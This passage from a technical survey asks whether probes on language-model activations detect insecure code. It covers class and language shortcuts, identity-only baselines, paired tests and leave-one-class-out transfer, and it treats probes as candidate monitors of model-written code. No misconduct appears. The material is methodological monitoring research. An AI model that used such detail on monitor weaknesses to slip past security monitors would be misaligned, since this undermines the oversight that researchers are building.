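Language is a weaker shortcut than class in Veracode's data. Language alone gives an AUC of 0.63, using the spring edition's four language rates and equal numbers of samples per language. Nearly all of the margin above chance (0.5) comes from Java, and without Java the AUC falls to 0.52.

A second estimate uses the pass rates that Sternfeld and colleagues report for the five languages of the CWEval benchmark. The estimate is for a dataset with equal numbers of samples from each language, where a program passes only if it is both functional and secure. For Qwen3-Coder, the strongest of the three main models, pass rates range from 33.3% in C to 56.0% in Python, and language alone gives an AUC of 0.60. For CodeLlama, the weakest, they range from 10.0% in C to 40.0% in Python, and the AUC is 0.67. For DeepSeek-Coder, the AUC is 0.63.

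Sternfeld and colleagues also tested two other models as a check. Their pass rates give 0.69 for gpt-oss, a 120-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, and 0.68 for a small version of Qwen2.5-Coder, so the language shortcut isn't necessarily weaker for a larger model.

Accuracy would not reveal this shortcut at all for CodeLlama. More than half of its programs in each language fail, so a predictor given only the language labels every program a failure and is right 78% of the time, the same as a predictor given no information. AUC still reflects the difference between languages because it depends only on the order of the scores.

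The overall failure rate counts broken programs as well as insecure ones, so the table compares it with the percentage of functional programs that are insecure. For Qwen3-Coder in Python, 88.0% of programs are functional and 56.0% are both functional and secure, so 36% of the functional programs are insecure (1 − 56.0/88.0).

| Language | Qwen3-Coder: all failures | Qwen3-Coder: insecure among working programs | CodeLlama: all failures | CodeLlama: insecure among working programs |
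|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 67 | 46 | 90 | 33 |
| Go | 61 | 39 | 86 | 65 |
| JavaScript | 57 | 29 | 74 | 47 |
| C++ | 48 | 27 | 81 | 54 |
| Python | 44 | 36 | 60 | 47 |

The order of the languages changes for both models when only working programs are counted. Python has the lowest failure rate for Qwen3-Coder, but its working programs are less secure than those in JavaScript and C++. The change is larger for CodeLlama, where C goes from worst to best. A probe that learned to associate C with failure would use the language in the wrong direction if it were tested only on working code.

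However, the C figure for CodeLlama is very uncertain. The benchmark has 20 tasks in C, and CodeLlama produced working code for about three of them, one of which was insecure. If one more of those programs had been insecure, the rate would have been 67% instead of 33%. The other figures are more reliable, but with 19 to 25 tasks per language, different results on a few tasks could change the order in the middle of the table.

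If a dataset contained equal numbers of working programs in each language, language alone would give an AUC of 0.59 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.61 for CodeLlama. The shortcut is somewhat weaker but still present, even though the languages have switched order.

These differences may not come from the languages themselves. The languages in CWEval don't cover exactly the same set of flaws, so a language can look worse because its tasks are harder. Veracode avoids this by using the same four classes in every language, but it has only five tasks for each combination of class and language. Both sets of results also differ from those of a 2025 study by Schreiber and Tippe of AI-generated code in public GitHub repositories, cited by Sternfeld and colleagues. That study found vulnerability rates from 9.8% to 42.1% across models and weakness types, with Python the most affected language, whereas Python was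 the safest in Veracode's tests. These two findings need not contradict each other, because developers use Python for different things than Java, and a repository contains the tasks that people chose. But a researcher can't assume that Python's insecure rate in one dataset will hold in a new one.

### When the labels create the difference

The share of flaws that a static analyser misses can vary by class and language. If a fraction p of the code in a group is truly insecure, and the analyser flags a fraction c of the insecure code and a fraction f of the secure code, the measured insecure rate is

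p · c + (1 − p) · f

Suppose 40% of the code in each of two classes is insecure. The analyser catches 90% of the flaws in one class and 30% in the other, with no false positives, so the measured insecure rates are 36% and 12%. In a dataset with equal numbers of samples from both classes, class identity alone gives an AUC of 0.66, although the true rates are the same.

A probe trained on these labels would learn to lower its score for the second class. In that class, 28 of every 100 samples are insecure but labeled secure, so the probe would also be penalized for correctly flagging them. A perfect detector of insecure code would therefore score too low even within the class. Within-cell AUC removes the effect of unequal coverage between cells, but it doesn't correct wrong labels within them.

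Similar errors can arise between languages. An analyser has to recognise the libraries that bring input into a program and the functions that clean that input. If it supports the common web frameworks in Java but not those in Go, it labels the same mistake insecure in Java and secure in Go.

Veracode chose its four classes partly because its analyser handles them accurately, so it didn't review the results by hand. It left out path manipulation, for instance, because a safe solution depends on which paths an application should allow. Choosing classes this way makes large coverage gaps less likely, but the claim of accuracy comes from Veracode itself.

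Veracode describes the analyser as neither flow sensitive nor path sensitive, which generally means that it doesn't fully track the order of statements or which branch of a program runs. Such an analyser can raise a false alarm when a program reads user input into a variable, cleans it and then uses the same variable. That would matter more for cross-site scripting and log injection, where the fix is to clean the data, than for cryptography, where the fix is to choose a different algorithm. Veracode says that its method can check all four classes with high accuracy, and false alarms would have to be extremely common to explain the whole 70-point gap. They could still explain part of it, and security tests that run the code would show how much.

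Static analysis can also give inconsistent results. Sternfeld and colleagues report that researchers examined CyberSecEval, a benchmark built from vulnerable open-source code, and found that its own analyser could reproduce fewer than a third of the vulnerable samples.

Broken code also causes differences. A program that never runs the database query has no SQL injection, so a scan will pass it. Veracode tests only whether the code compiles, not whether it works. It checked a small subset by hand and found extremely few cases where code was secure only because it didn't do the job. That may well hold for short functions with a few missing lines, but it would be riskier to assume for whole programs.

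For CodeLlama's C programs, the rate is 90% if broken code counts as a failure and 33% if it is left out. It would be 5% if a scan found no flaw in any of the broken programs. The same code could therefore give C any of these three rates in a probe dataset, depending on how broken programs are handled.

### Computing the identity-only baseline

Anyone who has trained a probe can compute this baseline in a few lines of code, because it needs only the weakness class, language and label of each sample.

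1. Use the same training and test samples as for the probe.
2. In the training set, compute the insecure rate of every weakness class.
3. Give each test sample the rate of its class. If the class doesn't occur in the training set, use the overall training rate.
4. Compute the AUC on the test set, and count every tie as half a win.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with languages as the groups, and again with cells.
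6. Report the three baselines next to the probe's pooled AUC, together with q, the share of test pairs that come from the same cell.

The rates have to come from the training set. If a researcher computes them on the test samples, each sample's own label helps set its score, which inflates the baseline's AUC when groups are small. If every group has only one sample, each rate equals that sample's label and the AUC is 1.

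Leaving out each sample in turn causes the opposite error. Removing an insecure sample lowers the rate of its class, and removing a secure one raises it. Every insecure sample then scores slightly lower than the secure samples in its class, so the baseline misranks all the pairs that should be ties. In the Veracode example, this would lower the AUC from 0.87 to 0.81.

Small cells need a further correction even when the rates come from the training set. A cell with two training samples, both insecure, gets a rate of 100%, but two samples are too few for a reliable estimate. One solution is to add a few imaginary samples to every cell, with the same insecure rate as the whole training set. With an overall rate of 40% and five imaginary samples, the cell's rate becomes (2 + 5 × 0.4) / (2 + 5), or 57%. The correction makes almost no difference in cells with many samples.

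The cell baseline is the hardest of the three to beat when there is enough data to estimate its rates, because it uses a separate rate for each combination of class and language, such as SQL injection in Java. With exact rates, its AUC is never lower than the class baseline's. If cell rates in Veracode's spring data matched the extreme case above, in which models fail every Java task on cross-site scripting and log injection, class and language together would give an AUC of about 0.91, compared with 0.86 for class alone. This assumes that each class has the same rate across the other three languages, and that SQL injection and cryptography have the same rate in Java.

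A researcher can estimate the uncertainty in the gap between probe and baseline by resampling the test set many times and computing the gap each time. The resampling should draw whole tasks rather than single completions, because treating ten answers to the same prompt as independent evidence would make the result look more certain than it is.

A probe that beats all three baselines uses information beyond class and language, but that information may be which task the code was written for. Within a single cell, one prompt may nearly always lead to insecure code and another almost never. If answers to the same prompt appear in both the training and test sets, the same procedure gives a prompt baseline, with prompts as the groups in step 2. If each prompt's answers are all in one set, the prompt baseline has no rates for the test samples and scores 0.5.

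## Does the signal survive when class and language are held fixed?

Part of the signal survives, but how much depends on whether the probe can compare two versions of a function. In human-written C code, a probe can tell the vulnerable version of a function from its fixed version in 87–88% of cases. Given only a single function, the same kind of probe reaches an AUC of only about 0.65. For model-written code, probes that read only the prompt reach about 0.70 within a single task and language, and another shortcut may explain some of that.

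### Three tests

The identity-only baseline shows how much of a probe's score could come from weakness class and programming language alone. Researchers can also design the test so that neither one improves the score. There are three ways to do this, each holding one more thing fixed than the one before.

The mildest is within-cell AUC. The researcher trains one probe on all the data but tests it only on pairs from the same cell, where the term w·a_g cancels. In the earlier notation, each cell g has its own AUC, A_gg, and the overall figure is a weighted average:

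within-cell AUC = Σ_g c_g · A_gg

The weights c_g add up to 1 and can be either proportional to the number of pairs in each cell or equal. A cell with 50 insecure and 50 secure samples has 2,500 pairs, while a cell with 5 and 95 has 475, so weighting by pairs gives the first cell about five times the influence. With equal weights, the average better reflects a typical class, but small cells add a lot of noise. With 5 insecure and 15 secure test samples, an AUC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.15. A cell where every sample has the same label has no pairs, so it doesn't contribute to the average.

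Class and language can't raise the within-cell AUC, but they can lower it, because the probe was trained on all the classes, and its weights may mostly distinguish between them. A low AUC could therefore mean that the activations contain no signal of insecurity, or that this probe failed to detect it.

Training a separate probe for each cell removes that ambiguity, because class and language never vary within a cell. But each probe then has fewer training samples. A logistic regression with 4,096 weights can fit almost any 200 training samples perfectly, whatever their labels, so a per-cell probe needs a heavy penalty on large weights or a smaller input. For instance, Melo and colleagues compress each activation to 50 numbers before they train a classifier.

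Matched pairs are the strictest of the three. The researcher takes an insecure and a secure version of the same code, either two answers to one prompt or a function before and after its fix, and checks which one the probe scores higher. The paired win-rate is the share of pairs the probe ranks correctly. Anything the two versions share cancels out, including the task, the project and most of the programmer's habits.

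*On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) uses this design for bugs in general. It contrasts a model's activations on correct and incorrect code for the same task. Ranking code by the resulting direction works better than ranking it by the model's token probabilities or stated confidence. Yan and Yao also built their per-class security probes from paired answers to the same prompt.

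### Task identity is the next shortcut

Tasks within a cell still differ in how often models write insecure code for them. In Veracode's tests, for example, models probably wrote insecure code less often for log-injection tasks with a variable called "username" than for those without one, because such names sometimes led models to sanitize the input.

Suppose the cell for path traversal in Python has two tasks, with 100 completions each. Models write insecure code in 80% of the completions that unpack an archive and 20% of those that open a file. A predictor that knows only the task then has an AUC of 0.80 inside the cell. The arithmetic is the same as for deserialization and certificate validation, with tasks in place of weakness classes. Neither measuring AUC within cells nor using a per-cell probe would correct for this shortcut.

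Putting all the completions of a prompt on one side of the train–test split stops the probe from memorising individual tasks, but the probe can still learn what hard tasks have in common. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe on a small Qwen model's activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model's first attempt at a programming task would be correct. The probe reached an AUC of 0.881 over 444 tasks. Prompt length alone predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations.

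With one attempt per task, every pair in that AUC compares two different tasks. The probe could therefore reach 0.881 just by recognising difficult tasks, without any information about whether a particular attempt will succeed. Predicting difficulty is useful, but difficulty is a property of the task. A security probe that recognised the prompts where models tend to write insecure code would likewise be detecting a useful property of the prompt.

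### Predicting insecure code within one task

Sternfeld and colleagues ran the most thorough per-cell test on model-written code. Their probes predict from an edited CWEval prompt whether the resulting program will both work and be secure.

Each token got 18 edits: six changed one letter, six changed three letters, and six swapped the whole token for a similar one. Prompts average between 100 and 146 tokens, depending on the language and model, so a task yields roughly 1,800 to 2,600 edited prompts. Some edits had surprisingly large effects. In a Python task to unpack an archive, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" made DeepSeek-Coder leave out the check that keeps files inside the destination folder.

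Sternfeld and colleagues describe each probe as covering one weakness class in one language, but each seems to cover a single task. For example, the benchmark has two entries for server-side request forgery, where an attacker gets a server to send requests to an address of their choosing, and the results list both. If each probe does cover one task, the task is held fixed as well as the class and language, which is stricter than a cell as defined here.

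Sternfeld and colleagues chose the layer and the type of probe once for each model. Logistic regression worked best for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, and a small neural network worked best for Qwen3-Coder. They trained a probe for a combination only if at least 10% of the edits changed the outcome, because fewer changes would leave too little data on the rarer outcome. They tested each probe on a random 20% of the edited prompts.

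The average AUC was about 0.70 for each of the three models, but AUC varied a lot by class. Sternfeld and colleagues sorted the classes into two groups by their usual fix. In nine input-handling classes, untrusted input reaches something sensitive, such as a database query, and the fix is to add a check or clean the input. In nine "secure-defaults" classes, the fix is to choose a safer value, such as a longer key. The average AUC was 0.753 for the input-handling classes and 0.674 for the secure-defaults classes (p = 0.009). The input-handling class had the higher AUC in 68 of the 81 possible pairings between the two groups.

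Their explanation is that adding a check changes the shape of a function, so a model has to plan for it early, while it can choose a key length when it reaches that token. Two exceptions fit this explanation quite well. The fix for weak AES encryption takes several statements, and that class has the highest AUC among the secure-defaults classes, at 0.761. The fix for XPath injection, where user input rewrites a query over an XML document, changes only the query and its arguments, and that class has the lowest AUC in the input-handling group, at 0.640.

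However, Sternfeld and colleagues sorted the classes by hand, and they acknowledge that someone else needs to verify the grouping. The p-value is weaker evidence if the scores influenced how they grouped the classes.

The combined label is also a problem because the probes may mostly be predicting broken code. Sternfeld and colleagues trained a second set of probes on whether the program works, ignoring security. These did about as well overall and again scored higher on input-handling classes than on secure defaults (0.731 versus 0.675, p = 0.031). The table compares the two sets of probes for some of the classes. A dash means no combination of model and language passed the 10% threshold.

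| Weakness | AUC for "works and is secure" | AUC for "works" |
|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 0.857 | – |
| Command injection | 0.830 | 0.713 |
| SQL injection | 0.780 | 0.758 |
| Weak AES encryption | 0.761 | 0.759 |
| Path traversal (archive) | 0.749 | – |
| Predictable salt | 0.698 | 0.710 |
| XPath injection | 0.640 | 0.665 |
| Signature verification | 0.588 | – |
| Weak DSA key | 0.584 | 0.611 |
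| Cross-site scripting | – | 0.872 |
| Log injection | – | 0.824 |

For most classes that appear in both columns, the two scores are so close that the security signal may add nothing. Command injection is the clearest exception, though the two averages may cover different models and languages.

The most informative rows are resource exhaustion (AUC 0.857), archive path traversal (0.749) and signature verification (0.588). Edits in these classes rarely changed whether the program worked but did change the combined label, so at least some of the label changes must be about security. These AUCs are decent evidence that the activations at the end of the prompt carry some information about security for some flaws, but three classes are too few for a general estimate.

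The threshold also removes the classes that matter most for the shortcut. Cross-site scripting and log injection had by far the highest insecure rates in Veracode's tests, but neither has a score for the combined label here. Within-cell tests have this weakness in general, because a more lopsided cell helps the identity-only baseline more and provides less evidence about the probe.

### What a random split of edited prompts leaves uncontrolled

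When the task is fixed, the samples differ only in the edit, so the edit could be a shortcut. Each token has 18 edits, and a random split puts about 14 in the training set and the rest in the test set. If damaging a particular token nearly always ruins the code, a probe can learn to recognise that the token is damaged.

In an invented example, a 100-token prompt leads to working, secure code when unedited. For each of five key tokens, 17 of the 18 edits make the code fail. For each of the other 95 tokens, one of the 18 does. That makes 180 of the 1,800 edits that change the outcome, or exactly 10%, the minimum for a probe. A predictor based only on whether an edit falls on one of the five key tokens would reach an AUC of 0.73, about the same as the real probes.

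Sternfeld and colleagues show two real prompts in which at least 70% of the edits to certain words, such as the example values in the instructions, changed the outcome. They also find that edits near the middle of the prompt do the most harm. In most cases, though, only a few of the 18 edits to a given token change the outcome, which limits how well a probe could do from position alone. They don't report a position baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 0.70 comes from position.

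Position is a slightly odd shortcut because the damaged word does cause the insecure code. A probe that uses position predicts correctly for one prompt because it has learned which words in that prompt are fragile, but this doesn't help with any other prompt. Its predictions can also be correct even if the model represents nothing about security before it starts writing.

Two changes to the analysis would address this without new data. The split could keep all 18 edits of a token on the same side, or better, all the edits in a stretch of the prompt, since neighbouring words may have similar effects. The AUC could also compare only edits to the same token, which is within-cell AUC with tokens as the cells. If the score stayed near 0.70, the probe would be responding to what the edit did to the model's plans, and the case for a real signal would be much stronger.

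### Vulnerable functions and their fixes

Melo and colleagues used existing C code and eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. Their main dataset has 1,618 pairs of functions, and they also analysed 423 pairs from SVEN and 4,101 from PreciseBugs, a collection of real fixes. Because all the functions are in C and come in pairs, neither language nor class predicts the label.

Their probes did much better at telling weakness classes apart (a median AUC of 0.877) than at telling vulnerable functions from fixed ones (0.648 at most). A small neural network did no better on the second task (0.635–0.644).

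For an easier test, Melo and colleagues then averaged the activations of the vulnerable functions in the training pairs at each layer, subtracted the average for the fixed ones, and scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction d. A pair counts as correctly ordered if the vulnerable version lies further along d than its fix. On separate test pairs, d ordered 87–88% correctly at most layers and 70% at the last one. Averages over groups of models were a little lower, at 83–86%.

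A probe that ranks 87% of pairs correctly but has an AUC of 0.648 sounds contradictory. A small example shows why it isn't.

| Function | Score when vulnerable | Score when fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| B | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| C | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The vulnerable version scores higher in all three pairs, so the paired win-rate is 100%. But AUC compares each vulnerable function with every fixed one, and the vulnerable version of C, for example, scores lower than the fixed versions of A and B. The vulnerable function scores higher in only six of the nine comparisons, so the AUC is 0.67.

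What matters is how much the scores vary between functions compared with how much the fix changes them. This can be estimated roughly from the two published figures. Assume that the scores are normally distributed, with standard deviation σ among vulnerable functions and also among fixed ones, and that both figures describe the same direction. (They don't quite, because Melo and colleagues trained the classifier separately.) Let m be the average drop in score from the fix and s the standard deviation of that drop. Then

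paired win-rate = Φ(m/s) and AUC = Φ(m/(σ√2))

A win-rate of 87.5% requires a drop of m = 1.15s, and an AUC of 0.648 requires m = 0.54σ. The drop is therefore about half the ordinary spread between functions, but it is consistent across pairs. Together, these values imply a correlation of about 0.89 between the scores of a function's two versions.

The earlier decomposition of AUC applies here, with functions as the groups. With 1,618 functions, only one comparison in 1,618 is between a function and its own fix, so AUC depends almost entirely on comparisons between unrelated functions. Some of the spread between functions must come from class, since the activations encode class strongly. A within-class AUC might therefore be higher than 0.648, but Melo and colleagues don't report one.

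The relevant number depends on how the probe is used. A reviewer of a proposed change has the code before and after, and Melo and colleagues suggest using the direction in that setting to flag edits that move the code towards the risky side. But when a model has just written a new function, there is no earlier version to compare it with. The 87–88% figure is good evidence that activations respond to vulnerability, or to something that accompanies it, but 0.648 is closer to how a detector would perform.

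### Length and the direction of edits

The probes could be detecting code length rather than the vulnerability itself, since the vulnerable versions tend to be longer. When Melo and colleagues predicted the activations from code length, subtracted the predictions and retrained the probes, the best AUC for each model stayed between 0.64 and 0.66.

The figures given after the length correction are AUCs, not win-rates, so they settle less than they appear to. C functions vary so much in length that a 20% difference does little to separate vulnerable functions from fixed ones in general. Within a pair, though, almost everything else is equal, and even a small difference in length could decide the order if it usually went the same way. Length is therefore a bigger threat to the 87–88% win-rate than to the 0.648 AUC.

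In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) trained linear probes on six open models, using 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions with no project in both the training and test sets. The probes ordered 81–82% of the pairs correctly. On pairs matched for length, they ordered 78% correctly, compared with 64% for a baseline based only on code token counts.

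So length explains only a small part of the ordering. The word-count baseline is a bigger problem, because it reaches half of the probe's margin over chance without using a language model. A fix that replaces an unsafe function with a safe one would be visible in the text alone.

The remaining 14 points could still reflect edits in general. In a dataset built from patches, the vulnerable version is always the older one, so a direction that tracked whether code was later changed would order the pairs just as well. Melo and colleagues say that ruling this out would require similar pairs from other kinds of edit, such as refactoring, where programmers reorganise code without changing what it does. They found very little such data, and the C++ refactoring dataset they mention has just 16 examples. Cichoń and Dmitruk's results give some reason for concern, because they find that their probe's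 signal follows the code that a patch adds.

The signal may still be useful. Many patches add a missing bounds check, and a probe that detects the missing check is doing what we want. But the probe might respond equally to a patch that adds logging. Commits that introduce a vulnerability would be a good test, because their newer version is the insecure one. If the probe still ranked the vulnerable version higher, age and editing could not explain the ranking.

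Comparing two answers to the same prompt avoids the problem, since neither is an edit of the other. Yan and Yao's results are more reassuring on this point than any of the work on patches.

### Detectors that score at chance

In *X-LocVul*, however, Le and Huynh (2026) conclude that their detectors don't reliably tell a vulnerable function from its patch. They fine-tuned two smaller code models, CodeBERT and UniXcoder, to detect vulnerable C and C++ functions. On vulnerable functions and their patched versions, every detector they trained had a paired accuracy between 49.7% and 50.3%.

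At first sight, this is hard to square with an 87% win-rate. But the detectors have to give each function a label, which requires a threshold, and theirs was very strict. On the main test set, they flagged only 2–13% of the vulnerable functions. Le and Huynh don't define paired accuracy. If it is the share of all the functions that get the right label, then it equals

1/2 + (share of vulnerable versions flagged − share of patched versions flagged)/2

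A detector that flags 5% of the vulnerable versions and none of the patched ones would score 52.5%. If the detectors flagged about as few functions here as in the main test, their accuracy could not have been much above 50%, however they ranked the two versions in each pair. In a separate test on newer code, a detector ranked functions with an AUC of 0.782 but, at its threshold, flagged none of the vulnerable ones. Le and Huynh kept only aggregate results, so the ranking within pairs can't be recovered.

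Another of their experiments tests the role of class more directly. They trained UniXcoder to predict the weakness class as well as whether the code was vulnerable, then repeated the training with the class labels randomly shuffled. The shuffled labels worked just as well, so at least for this model, learning the true weakness class did not improve vulnerability detection.

In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) report results for both members of each pair, which helps connect ordering with labelling. Their probe reads a model's activations on a C or C++ function and some context, such as a static analyser's findings. It can learn which tokens to weigh most heavily, and its training includes a term that rewards ranking a vulnerable function above its fixed version. They tested it with three open models on 435 pairs from PrimeVul, a benchmark built from real fixes.

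Accuracy was 59–60%. The probe labelled both versions correctly in 20–22% of pairs and got both wrong in only 2–3%. In the remaining pairs, about three quarters of the total, it gave the two versions the same label. So when the probe does distinguish between the versions, it is right about nine times out of ten, which is close to Melo and colleagues' 87–88%. (These are probably the easier pairs, where the fix changes the score most.)

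The two designs also give nearly the same weak absolute signal in C-family code, even though they use different datasets. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the best of the three models, the probe flagged about 60% of the vulnerable functions and 40% of the fixed ones, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.64 under the normal approximation.

Lbath and Amini also checked whether the probe was recognising projects. When no project appeared in both the training and test folds, accuracy fell by only 1.3 to 2.7 points. Replacing their learned weighting of tokens with a plain average lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, which suggests that the evidence is concentrated in a few tokens and that averaging dilutes it. Simple probes may therefore be weak partly because of how they combine tokens.

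### How much remains, and for which classes

The table compares the main results. "Balanced" means that half the code samples in every class are insecure, so knowing the class can't help tell secure code from insecure code, even though the comparisons include samples from different classes.

| Source | Code | Weakness class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sternfeld and colleagues | Model-written, five languages, probe reads the prompt | Fixed | AUC about 0.70 |
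| Wiryadi | Human-written Python | Balanced | AUC 0.77–0.85 |
| Melo and colleagues | Human-written C | Balanced | AUC up to 0.648 |
| Melo and colleagues | Human-written C | Fixed, with the function | 87–88% of pairs in order |
| Cichoń and Dmitruk | Human-written C and C++ | Fixed, with function and length | 78% of pairs in order |
| Lbath and Amini | Human-written C and C++ | Balanced | 59–60% accuracy |

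Some signal seems to survive when class and language are held fixed, since many separate tests with different models, datasets and types of probe score above chance. But the signal is modest. Suppose 20% of the samples in a cell are insecure and a reviewer has time to read only the highest-scoring 20%. If scores are normally distributed, the reviewer would find about 34% of the insecure samples with an AUC of 0.65, 39% with 0.70 and 51% with 0.80, compared with 20% if the samples were chosen at random.

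The evidence is strongest for flaws in how code handles input. All four classes in Wiryadi's Python data are of this kind: path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. The AUCs of 0.77–0.85 come from only 152 test functions, so each has a standard error of nearly 0.04, but even the lowest is well above the result for C. Sternfeld and colleagues find the same advantage for input handling in model-written code. The type of flaw may not explain the whole gap between Python and C, because the datasets and the ways of combining tokens also differ.

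For flaws that depend on one bad choice, such as a short key, the signal before the model starts writing is weak and sometimes barely above chance. It may well be stronger after the model has written the line containing that choice. Sternfeld and colleagues propose testing this with probes that read activations during generation.

The evidence is less clear for memory-safety flaws. In human-written C, Melo and colleagues' direction orders pairs about as well for these flaws as for other families, so there is some signal. But none of the 18 classes that Sternfeld and colleagues scored on the combined label is a memory-safety flaw like the out-of-bounds write, and we don't know whether a probe could detect one in code that a model has just written. None of these papers reports within-cell AUC for a single probe trained on model-written code across many classes and languages, which is the figure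 needed to judge a general monitor.

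## Does the signal carry over to weakness classes left out of training?

A monitor for everyday coding will encounter kinds of flaws that its training data didn't cover. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) used a language model to pick out ordinary Python coding problems whose solutions could contain a security flaw. The 1,327 problems it picked covered at least 78 weakness classes, while Wiryadi trains on four.

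Some signal carries over in human-written code. Wiryadi's probes ranked a vulnerable Python function above its fixed version in 61–67% of cases when the vulnerability came from a class left out of training, where guessing would give 50%. Transfer between families of C vulnerabilities looks much stronger, but those results are more open to other explanations. Nobody appears to have published such a test for model-written code.

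### Leave-one-CWE-out, step by step

The standard way to run the test is to leave out each class in turn.

1. Hold out every sample of one weakness class, in all languages.
2. Choose the layer, the token position and the penalty on large weights using only the remaining classes. The best way is to run the same procedure on a smaller scale: leave out each remaining class in turn and keep the settings with the highest average AUC on the classes left out.
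3. Train the probe on all the remaining classes with those settings.
4. Score the held-out samples, and compute AUC only from pairs of held-out samples in the same language.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for every class.
6. Report the AUC of each class and its number of insecure and secure samples, as well as the average.

As with any within-cell AUC, knowing the class or the language can't help in step 4, so an identity-only baseline scores exactly 0.5.

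The inner loop in step 2 matters because ordinary cross-validation selects the settings that work best on weakness classes already in the training data. Those settings could include a layer where the probe can easily identify the class.

Very different per-class scores can produce the same average. An average of 0.65 could mean 0.65 on every class, which would favour a shared signal, or 0.80 on half of the classes and 0.50 on the rest, which we'd expect if the successful classes each had a close relative in the training data. Some classes may also score below 0.5, and researchers should report those scores as they are, because reversing the probe for such classes would turn chance results into apparent successes. If a class with plenty of samples scores 0.35, the probe has probably found a real signal, but one that works in the opposite direction for that class.

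### Errors that undo the test

Choosing the layer by its score on the held-out class is the easiest way to inflate the result. With 50 insecure and 50 secure samples, the AUC of a probe that detects nothing has a standard error of about 0.06. A researcher who tried ten such probes with independent scores and kept the best would report an AUC of 0.59 on average, rather than 0.5. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the inflation from a real layer sweep is usually smaller.

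A less obvious mistake is to pool the held-out scores of all classes and compute a single AUC. Each round trains a new probe with its own w and b, so scores from different rounds aren't comparable, and the errors can be large. In the dataset built from Veracode's rates, the insecure rate ranges from 13% for cryptography to 88% for log injection. If each probe learned only the overall insecure rate of its training data, it would give every held-out sample the same score, 0.38 for log injection and 0.63 for cryptography. The classes with the most insecure code would therefore get the lowest scores, and the pooled AUC would be 0.13 even though the AUC within every class would be 0.5.

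Pooling can also raise the AUC. If a probe has learned that cross-site scripting code is usually insecure, it may give high scores to all log-injection code because the two look alike. The pooled AUC then rises without the probe separating secure from insecure log-injection code.

Many samples belong to more than one class. In Wang and colleagues' data, 34% of the problems had two or more CWE labels. If a researcher holds out SQL injection but keeps samples labeled both "SQL injection" and "improper input validation", the held-out class is still in the training data. Wiryadi counts a vulnerability as unseen only if none of its labels is among the four training classes.

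The labels can also be wrong. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) compared the CWE labels in public datasets with the current records of the US National Vulnerability Database. The labels matched for 75% of the samples in PrimeVul, 71% in BigVul and 43% in DiverseVul. Anyone who holds out a class by filtering on DiverseVul's original labels may leave many of its samples in the training set under other labels.

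Even when the labels are correct, holding out a single class can leave close relatives in the training data, because the CWE list is a hierarchy. CWE-119 covers operations outside the bounds of a memory buffer, and the out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) and out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) are special cases of it. Holding out CWE-787 while training on the other two barely tests transfer. Melo and colleagues found that probes have trouble telling some of these memory classes apart, so their activations may be nearly the same. Removing the held-out class's parents, children and siblings from the training data as well fixes this problem.

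Finally, all code from one project or prompt template should go in either the training set or the test set, not both. Two prompts can describe the same web application and differ only in whether the missing line writes to a page or to a log. These prompts count as different weakness classes, but their completions share most of their text.

Splitting by project makes detection harder whether or not the weakness class is new. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) fine-tuned two models on vulnerable and patched C and C++ functions, all involving memory or resource flaws, and tested the models on new fix patterns within known classes, on withheld projects and on vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024. Accuracy fell by more than 35 percentage points towards chance as the code became less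 familiar, and new projects caused the sharpest drop. A low score on an unseen class therefore needs to be compared with the same probe's score on a seen class from equally unfamiliar projects.

### Holding out one class or a whole family

Holding out a single weakness class tests whether a probe can detect a new flaw that resembles those in its training data, while holding out a whole family tests whether the signal extends to flaws with a different structure. Results for the same model can be quite different on the two tests.

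Suppose there are four injection classes whose directions have a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.5, and the direction for out-of-bounds writes is orthogonal to all four. A probe trained on only one class reaches an AUC of 0.80 on that class. With the same formula as before, a probe trained equally on three of the injection classes reaches 0.75 on those three, 0.70 on the fourth and 0.50 on out-of-bounds writes. A researcher who leaves out only the fourth injection class would see the AUC fall by just 0.05 and could wrongly conclude that the probe detects insecurity in general, when it does no better than chance on out-of-bounds writes.

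Wang and colleagues split weakness classes into families in a way that could be reused for probes, although they built the split for fine-tuning models to write secure code. They sorted the classes by hand into two clusters, with 27 related to injection and 15 related to memory safety. They trained only on problems whose labels all fall in one cluster and tested on tasks from the other, and they also did the reverse.

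Some of the cluster assignments are debatable. The injection cluster includes format-string flaws (CWE-134), which attackers often use to corrupt memory, and the memory cluster includes infinite loops. Memory-safety flaws also occur mostly in C and C++, so a probe trained on injection flaws in Python could fail on the memory cluster just because the language changed.

The fine-tuned model, QwQ 32B, wrote more secure code for the held-out cluster, whichever cluster was held out. The size of the improvement is unclear, because Wang and colleagues report a higher share of programs that are both correct and secure than of correct programs that are secure, which is impossible. The model also seems to have learned a habit of checking for flaws, which is a simpler explanation for the improvement than a shared representation of insecurity. Wang and colleagues generated the training solutions with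 a prompt that made a teacher model reason through possible flaws. When they used the same prompt on coding problems with no security relevance, the share of correct programs that were secure still rose by 25.9 points, compared with 30.0 points for security-relevant problems. For research on probes, the way the study splits weaknesses into clusters is more useful than its result.

### Python probes on unseen kinds of vulnerability

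Wiryadi's experiment comes closer than any other to testing a security probe on weakness classes left out of training. Wiryadi fits one probe for each of five open models on SVEN's Python pairs, which cover four weakness classes, and chooses each probe's settings using only those classes.

The test data come from PatchEval, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities with public CVE identifiers. Of the Python vulnerabilities, 234 have no label among the four training classes, and developers fixed 147 of those by changing a single function. Where a patch changes several functions, Wiryadi matches each one with its fixed version and averages the differences in score. Another 169 vulnerabilities share a label with the training data and serve as the reference for classes seen in training.

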